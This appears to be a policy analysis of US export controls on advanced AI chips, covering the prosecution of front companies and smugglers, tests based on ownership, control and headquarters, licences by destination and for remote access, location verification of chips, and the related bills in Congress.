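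Banks notice some schemes that exporters miss. American banks must report suspicious payments to the Treasury's financial-crime unit, which works with BIS on export cases. In 2023 the unit analysed 333 such reports about possible evasion of the export controls on Russia, covering almost $1 billion in transactions. Payments were also revealing in the ALX Solutions and EarthMade cases. But a payment from Hong Kong to an American computer dealer is ordinary on its own. To recognise it as suspicious, the bank would need to know what the dealer had told its supplier.

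Customs data can show a mismatch, such as a new company importing far more servers than it could plausibly use. Officials can then stop the next shipment before proving who ordered it. BIS detained 705 shipments and seized 232 in fiscal 2025, though its annual report doesn't give the number that contained AI chips.

### Proving what a seller knew

Once investigators have traced the chips, the proof they need depends on the penalty they seek. Civil penalties carry strict liability, so BIS generally needs to show only that someone shipped goods without a required licence. A criminal conviction for breaking export controls requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully, meaning they knew their conduct was unlawful. A convicted individual can face up to 20 years in prison.

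Strict liability is of limited use against fronts because it mostly applies to the wrong party. If a manufacturer sells servers to a dealer in California and the dealer ships them to China, the dealer has broken the rule, and it may have few assets left or an owner who has fled. Avellar and Grunewald note that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they knew of the planned diversion. If a case rests on ignored warning signs, prosecutors have to show what the signs were and who saw them.

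The Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* reports that Cadence admitted selling to China's National University of Defense Technology under a cover name. On the day BIS listed the university in February 2015, Cadence's export control officer emailed staff in the United States and China that sales to it would need a licence. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary nevertheless installed equipment on the university's campus, and university staff downloaded software from Cadence's website.

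Other messages showed that some employees were hiding the connection. In October 2019, more than four years after the head of sales told colleagues to use the cover name, an employee in China had a colleague recall a weekly email and resend it without its reference to the Chinese military. Sales staff also earned commissions on the business. By September 2020, Cadence had made at least 59 illegal exports through the front.

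A single front had kept a listed university supplied for more than five years. When the front became too risky, Cadence stopped selling to it but let it transfer its contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer. Some Cadence employees regarded the front and Phytium as effectively the same company. Cadence kept supplying Phytium until February 2021, and BIS listed Phytium that April.

Investigators could get this evidence because Cadence was an American company with its own email records and much to lose by resisting. But the Justice Department gave it only partial credit for cooperating, because it had not volunteered some relevant communications or arranged interviews with certain employees in China. The department doesn't give the reasons for these omissions. Chinese law would be an obstacle in many such cases, because it forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law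 enforcement without official approval.

If the front and its customer are both in China or Hong Kong, investigators may get neither internal records nor the defendants. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and it suspended its extradition agreement with Hong Kong in 2020. A grand jury can still indict someone who is out of reach, as in the cases of Steven Chang and Sam Shao, but the evidence won't be tested in court unless the defendant travels to a country that will extradite them.

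A BIS case generally takes four to five years, according to the May 2026 audit, which found that the agency had closed only seven of the 290 cases it opened on exports to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. The government usually has five years from a violation to bring export-control charges, so an investigation that starts late can miss the deadline. Cadence agreed to pause the five-year limit, but a hostile defendant has no reason to do so. The law firm Torres Trade Law expects extra staff to speed up enforcement, though they could do little to obtain records held in China.

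### Penalties and profits

BIS's civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for exports to a company on the Entity List. David Peters, the head of enforcement at BIS, told Congress that month that this was the legal maximum. The civil limit is the greater of about $374,000 and twice the transaction's value, according to Peters (2026), so the Applied Materials exports were worth about $126 million.

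These totals depend heavily on a few large American companies. BIS imposed $108 million in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, and $95 million of that came from Cadence. The other 52 cases averaged about $250,000 each, less than the price of one AI server. BIS also counted 65 criminal convictions that year, but its list includes people who smuggled guns to Mexico and stolen cars overseas, so the count is a poor measure of chip enforcement.

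Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports. That may well be true of cases against companies like Cadence, but an empty shell company can't pay a large fine. Cadence paid $140.6 million in all, about three times the $45.3 million that Kharon gives as the value of its sales to the university.

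Reliable figures for smugglers' profits are scarce. The Financial Times found in July 2025 that racks of eight Nvidia B200 chips were selling in China for about 50 percent more than in the United States. Suppose a smuggler keeps that whole markup and the only punishment is a fine of twice what the servers cost. If *p* is the chance of having to pay the fine, the expected profit for each dollar spent on servers is:

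*0.50 − 2p*

Smuggling then pays unless the chance of a penalty is at least 25 percent. Peters has suggested that penalties could start at four times the value of the transaction, according to New Kerala, an Indian news site. That would lower the break-even chance to 12.5 percent. A middleman who keeps only 10 percent of the transaction's value after paying for freight, false papers and helpers would break even at 5 percent under the present limit and 2.5 percent under Peters's suggestion.

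Nobody knows the real chance of a penalty, and the calculation leaves out two large effects. Prison and the seizure of proceeds make smuggling much less attractive to someone living in the United States, such as Hsu. But a buyer in China can avoid both punishments, and can also avoid the fine by letting the front company go bankrupt.

Higher fines would therefore mainly influence the American suppliers, which have money and want to stay in business, and might lead them to spend more on checking customers. Peters also cautioned that penalties should not discourage companies from reporting their own violations. That risk matters because a supplier that discovers a front among its customers may be the only one outside the scheme who knows about it.

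## Other ways to decide who may buy

Penalties come after the goods have shipped, so to prevent a sale, the rules must specify which buyers need a licence. A 50 percent stake is only one possible test. BIS could lower the percentage or consider who controls the buyer. For AI chips, it already considers where the buyer's parent company is based and, since November 2026, the country of delivery and who will use the chips remotely.

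### A lower ownership threshold

BIS explained in the Federal Register that it chose 50 percent because exporters already used that figure for Treasury sanctions and because it expected a lower figure to be more burdensome. It still asked for views on a lower figure, and the notice as a whole received 29 comments.

The most likely alternative is a 25 percent threshold, which other American laws already use. Under the Commerce Department's rules for the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories, a company can count as a "foreign entity of concern" if the Chinese government holds 25 percent of its votes. The 2025 tax law denies some clean-energy credits to a company in which a single owner from China, or from a few other countries, holds 25 percent. These precedents are weaker than they look, because both laws govern subsidies, whereas a company that fails BIS's test can lose its suppliers.

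A 25 percent threshold would cover several companies that the present rule misses or may soon miss. They include UNIC Capital, in which SMIC reportedly holds 49.5 percent; SMSC, in which SMIC holds 40.06 percent; and Wuhan Xinxin, in which YMTC plans to keep 29.2 percent.

The lower threshold would also make the seller give up more in a real sale. The machinery maker that kept 49 percent of its factory company would have to go below 25 percent, giving up more than three quarters of the profits if profits follow the shares. It would probably also lose its veto over major decisions, which takes more than a third of the votes. In a sham sale, a nominee owner could hold 76 percent on its behalf as easily as 51 percent, so the lower threshold would mostly affect honest sellers and leave the nominee problem unchanged.

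The burden on lawful trade could grow quickly, because a covered owner's stake counts in full at the next level. With a 25 percent threshold, a listed company's economic share of a covered company two steps down could be as small as 6.25 percent:

*0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625*

The lower threshold might reach much of Tsinghua Unigroup, one of China's largest chip groups. Wise Road, the listed investment firm, and its subsidiaries own 39.81 percent of a fund that holds 20.04 percent of Unigroup's parent, so the threshold would cover that fund. Wise Road's vehicles also have 38.76 percent of a second fund, which holds another 12.61 percent of the parent. If the threshold covered both funds, restricted owners would hold at least 32.65 percent of the parent. The restrictions would then extend to every foreign company in which the parent holds at least a quarter, including much of the Unigroup group.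 Some officials would welcome that, but it seems better to make such a broad restriction on Unigroup openly, by listing it.

### A test of control

The European Union and Britain consider control as well as ownership when they apply sanctions. They can freeze the assets of a company that a sanctioned person controls with a minority stake, or with no shares at all. EU guidance lists signs of control, such as the power to appoint most of the directors or to use the company's assets as one's own. Under British regulations, a person controls a company if it is reasonable to expect that they could have its affairs run as they wish.

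A control test would cover many of the arrangements that a 50 percent test misses. A voting agreement, a fund run by a listed general partner or a right to appoint the board would each count as control. The machinery maker would gain nothing by selling 51 percent of the factory to a friendly co-owner and continuing to run it. A front that acts independently and resells for profit would still pass, because no listed party controls it.

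It is hard to know where control ends. In October 2023 the English Court of Appeal considered the British control test in *Mints v National Bank Trust*. The bank, almost wholly owned by Russia's central bank, was suing members of the Mints family. The defendants argued that sanctioned people, including President Putin, controlled the bank. The court let the lawsuit continue on other grounds, but it said that Putin could control the bank through his political office. It acknowledged that, on this reading, he might control every company in Russia.

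A month later, in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil and Gas*, a High Court judge declined to treat the oil company Lukoil's trading arm as controlled by Putin, reasoning that the test concerned influence a person already had rather than influence they could acquire. The British government also said in guidance that it does not presume an official controls every company in the country they govern. This made the test more workable, but reaching an answer about some of Russia's best-known companies took litigation and government intervention.

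An American exporter would face the same question about China, where state funds and party committees have some influence over many private companies, and would have to answer it without a court's power to demand documents. If BIS applied strict liability to control, as it does to ownership, an exporter could break the law by misjudging a relationship that lawyers disagree about. A control test therefore seems better suited to the committee that lists companies, which can weigh evidence, than to a sales department. The present compromise treats signs of control as a red flag, which covers fewer companies but spares exporters that risk.

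### The headquarters test

Since 17 November 2023, BIS's rule for AI chips has depended on whether the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country such as China, not on any ownership percentage. Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* explains that BIS presumed it would approve licence applications for sales to some countries outside the embargoed group, but presumed it would refuse them if the buyer or its ultimate parent was Chinese.

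The test covers unlisted Chinese companies and their new subsidiaries abroad without requiring a seller to add up ownership stakes. But Chinese-owned businesses with harmless uses for the chips need the same licence as a military contractor.

For about a year, it was unclear whether BIS was still enforcing the test. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The rule moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into this worldwide requirement. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and a company could read that announcement as covering the headquarters requirement too.

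BIS rejected that reading on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the requirement predates the AI Diffusion Rule and still applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere outside the United States. On 17 June, its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the requirement applies to servers and other products containing the chips.

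The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) calls the situation in the year before the guidance an ambiguity. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, considered it a very serious problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026). He argued that Chinese companies could set up subsidiaries in friendlier countries, buy chips there and use them remotely. He also said the guidance left open whether BIS was enforcing the separate checks on orders placed with chip factories such as TSMC.

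The scale of these purchases is uncertain. Tom's Hardware reports that an anonymous source told the South China Morning Post the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, but the article gives this as a number of chips in its headline and of servers in its text. A typical AI server holds eight chips, so the two versions differ roughly eightfold, and neither is based on published records.

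BIS is probably right about the law, since declining to enforce new requirements does not cancel older ones. But it bears much of the blame for the confusion. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the guidance came just after the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS had not completed the notifications its non-enforcement policy required. The guidance also lets "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using chips they already have until further notice, but Baker McKenzie observes that BIS did not define the term. A Chinese subsidiary that bought chips during that year might claim to be one.

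A nominee owner can defeat the headquarters test much as it defeats an ownership test. The guidance does not define "ultimate parent company", which could mean the company at the top of a chain of majority stakes or the one that directs the group. Suppose a Chinese company holds 49 percent of a Singapore data-centre firm and a Singaporean nominee holds 51 percent. If the parent is the majority owner, the share register would show a Singaporean parent. If BIS discovered that the nominee held the shares for the Chinese company, it could argue that the parent had been Chinese all along.

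Ownership by a wealthy individual creates a further gap. If a Chinese citizen personally owns a Singapore company that is run from Singapore, there may be no parent company in China. BIS could argue that a firm run from Shenzhen has its headquarters there whatever its registered address, but an exporter would have to find out where the managers worked. Companies can also move their headquarters openly, as the AI start-up Manus did when it moved from China to Singapore in 2025. Such moves may not always be real changes of management.

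### Licences by destination and by use

The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Its strength is that a seller can check a delivery country more easily than a buyer's hidden parent company. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these countries because it saw a higher risk of diversion there, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. The rule calls the chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors because an executive order told agencies to adopt that term for artificial intelligence, not for machines more capable than people.

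At least six of the nine alleged or suspected diversion cases described earlier involved Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. If the rule had applied, an order for a local company in one of those countries would have needed a licence even if nobody suspected a Chinese customer. Officials could have asked about the data centre and its finances before the servers left. But they would have relied partly on the buyer's documents, and the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly falsified such documents. A smuggler who labels chips as ordinary computer parts, as prosecutors allege happened in Operation Gatekeeper, would not apply for a licence.

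Smugglers could also exploit the exemption for recipients with an American parent. A smuggler in California could set up a Malaysian subsidiary and present it as the final user, and the first shipment could then go without official approval. The seller would have to report the sale, which would create a record, and the onward shipment to China would still be illegal. This is a realistic risk because several of the alleged fronts were American companies.

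The rule causes delay and uncertainty for honest buyers in the five countries, and buyers elsewhere may face the same problems later if smugglers move there. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls. This gives governments a reason to cooperate but could damage relations with partners whose help American investigators need.

One advantage of a licence over a simple ban is that BIS can attach conditions to it. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, BIS considers sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, and the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

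Remote access had long been outside the controls. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore use chips in Malaysia that would have needed a licence to be shipped to China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS warned in May 2025 that it might list foreign companies that helped Chinese parties train AI models for weapons or military intelligence, even if they had broken no export rule.

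The November rule goes much further. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to or for companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. The unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers:

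*1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units per chip*

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 chips*

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each, worth about $27 million at the price in the EarthMade indictment. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. About 333 of Nvidia's B200 chips would be enough, because each counts for roughly 36,000 units.

A customer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s in each of several places. The rule partly addresses this by counting "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. Training one large model across several sites usually requires close links between them, so splitting up the chips would probably not help a customer avoid the threshold. Splitting them might work better for answering users' questions with a finished model, because separate copies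 can run in unconnected buildings.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, which reduces the burden on ordinary business but gives customers a reason to misdescribe their work. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements can be contested, so operators may face disputes over contracts they thought were lawful.

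Cloud customers can use fronts too. A Singapore company might rent chips and pass the access to a Chinese developer. The rule requires data centres and chip sellers to look for direct or indirect Chinese "ownership or control" of their customers, which raises the same difficulties as the control test. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that a customer whom one provider refuses can also split its work among several others. Providers already have billing records of each customer's chip hours, but these don't show what the customer rents elsewhere.

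### Approving buyers in advance

BIS could reverse the burden of proof by letting buyers receive chips freely only after it has approved them. Unlike under the Entity List, a new shell company would start with no access, so a smuggler would gain nothing by dissolving one unapproved company and forming another.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have expanded an existing scheme of this kind, the validated end user programme for data centres. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), companies from the United States and 18 allies could have sought approval covering many countries, with limits on where they put their computing power. Companies from elsewhere, except the embargoed countries and Macau, could have sought approval for a single country. BIS has now rescinded most of the rule. Under the existing scheme,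 approved data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, so inspectors can check the number of machines against a record.

BIS uses a similar approach for companies that design chips and order them from factories. Since January 2025, a factory has had to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless it can show otherwise, and an approved designer can overcome that presumption more easily. BIS (2026) has given designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, after which an applicant may hold temporary status for 180 days. The November rule made the presumption harder to overcome for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. Under these rules, TSMC would have had to examine Sophgo's order for a large chip much more closely, whoever owned Sophgo.

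Under advance approval, one dishonest director or reseller could still use an approved company's name to supply a barred customer, as the Super Micro allegations suggest, so approval has to be followed by checks. Advance approval also favours big firms that can afford the application. A university spin-off with a legitimate need for 16 chips could wait months behind a cloud company ordering 16,000. Exempting small orders would avoid this, but smugglers would then split their orders to qualify.

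The table compares the results of these tests for three hypothetical buyers of AI servers in Malaysia. In the first, a listed Chinese company owns 49 percent and runs the business, while a passive local investor owns 51 percent. The second belongs on paper to a local nominee, who holds it for an unlisted Chinese company. The third is an independent Malaysian dealer who secretly plans to resell the servers to China.

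| Test | 49 percent Chinese company | Nominee for an unlisted Chinese company | Independent dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent owned by listed companies | No licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| 25 percent owned by listed companies | Licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Control by a listed company | Licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
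| Chinese headquarters or parent | Depends on the meaning of "ultimate parent" | Licence needed, but the register hides the reason | No licence needed |
| Delivery to Malaysia | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Advance approval | Approval needed | Approval needed | Approval needed |

The table considers each test by itself. A seller who knew of the dealer's plan would need a licence regardless of the test. If the seller doesn't know of the plan, only the last two tests bring the dealer into contact with officials, and even then the dealer may persuade them that the servers are staying in Malaysia.

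### Checking where the chips are

Checks after delivery can show whether the dealer told the truth. Avellar and Grunewald compare several methods that they think BIS or private auditors could introduce within about a year. They rate visits to data centres as highly effective but intrusive and expensive. Live video tours cost less but are easier to stage, perhaps with AI-generated footage. They suggest accredited auditors could do some of this work, though no accreditation system exists yet.

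One of their less familiar proposals is to pick chips at random and ask the customer to send them back at short notice. Random selection lets a small number of requests test a large inventory. If a customer has diverted a tenth of its chips, 20 requests have an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them:

*1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88*

The customer could claim that a chip had broken or gone missing, but several such claims would justify a visit. Honest customers would lose the use of working chips for a while.

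Location verification could run almost continuously. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay means at most 100 kilometres of distance. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

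A slow answer proves less, because network congestion in Singapore could also cause it, but it is a reason to send an inspector. The non-working replicas in the Super Micro case could not have answered at all. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and not invasive, but warn that it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It would also fail if a smuggler extracted the secret key and used it to answer from a decoy.

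Location checks do not depend on who owns the buyer, so using a nominee does not help a buyer pass them. They also do not reveal who is using a chip. A server in Malaysia that a Chinese company operates remotely will pass every location check, so the remote-access rule has to cover that case separately. Measuring use on the chip itself is further off. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

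### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, lists the options in the draft as facility inspections, statements by companies and signals from the chips. A company's own statement about where its servers are adds little, because a front company can lie.

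The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

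Nvidia's later actions support Foster. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible in general, though tracking a cooperative cloud company is easier than tracking a smuggler who controls the machine and its network connection.

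Nvidia's better objection, made in 2025, is that building backdoors or remote "kill switches" into chips would give hackers something to exploit. This does not rule out location checks, because a chip can send a signed reply to a location request without letting anyone switch it off or read its data. Foreign customers may still distrust such checks. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied building any.

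Two other bills would restrict sales more directly. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to stop licences for other advanced chips. It also addresses remote access. The MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines, would give allies 150 days to align their controls.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the package on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). By 9 December all three bills were in the House's final version of the annual defence policy bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure from the previous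 year's defence bill.

A separate proposal, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the fines that result from their information. Senators introduced it in April 2025, and it is not one of the three bills in the defence package. It could help expose front companies, because an employee or a freight handler may know things that don't appear in any register. The rewards would be largest in cases like Cadence, where an informant could have received between $9.5 million and $28.5 million from BIS's $95 million penalty. If a fine goes uncollected because the shell company has no assets, the informant would get nothing, so Congress would need to fund rewards for those cases in some other way.

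### The case against tighter controls

Each added test burdens honest companies. Screening alone can take a great deal of staff time, and lost sales may cost them more. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, according to Faisal, but has stopped selling licensed H200s there and told investors to expect no revenue from the country. The Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the patterns on chips, expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Jensen Huang called the chip controls a failure in May 2025, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent and that the controls had spurred Chinese rivals.

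Sellers can recover part of that loss while chips are scarce, because other customers will buy the chips that China cannot. Tom's Hardware notes that TSMC has reportedly sold its most advanced capacity through 2028. The January 2026 rule requires sellers to show that exports to China will not take factory capacity from American customers. Huang's concern about rivals is harder to answer, because a protected home market gives Chinese chipmakers income and experience that they keep even if the controls later end.

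China can also retaliate, as it may have done with rare earths after the Affiliates Rule. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that China objected in July to adding the three bills to the defence package. But on 24 November 2026, five days after the new chip rule took effect, China extended its suspension of restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony. So the tighter chip control did not end the truce, at least initially. A broad ownership rule covering ordinary industrial goods might provoke more retaliation, because it affects many more Chinese companies.

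Some critics argue that controlling hardware is futile. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examines the published code and documents for Hunyuan-Large, a language model from the Chinese technology group Tencent. Tencent trained it on Nvidia H20 chips, which American rules then allowed in China, and reported leading results on several tests. Its methods for getting more from weaker hardware included a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text, lower-precision arithmetic and ways of spreading a model's data across many chips. *Whack-a-Chip* argues that if software can make up for slower chips, a limit based on chip performance will keep falling behind.

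The Tencent case is good evidence that a company can train a strong model on permitted chips, but weaker evidence that better chips no longer matter. Tencent's model was compared with other openly available models of 2024, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, and American developers can use the same efficient methods on faster hardware. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three quarters of the H100's performance, but by BIS's measure it reaches only 15 percent, or about 2,368 units against 15,832. The H20's larger memory makes up for some of this gap, which suggests that BIS had based its limits on the wrong features. The United States began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025.

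The same paper finds that Tencent used the restricted A100 and H100 for other models. Tencent could have bought some of the A100s lawfully before the controls, but demand for restricted chips has persisted. In 2025, buyers in China were paying about 50 percent more than the American price for smuggled B200s. They would have little reason to pay that premium if permitted chips and clever software worked as well.
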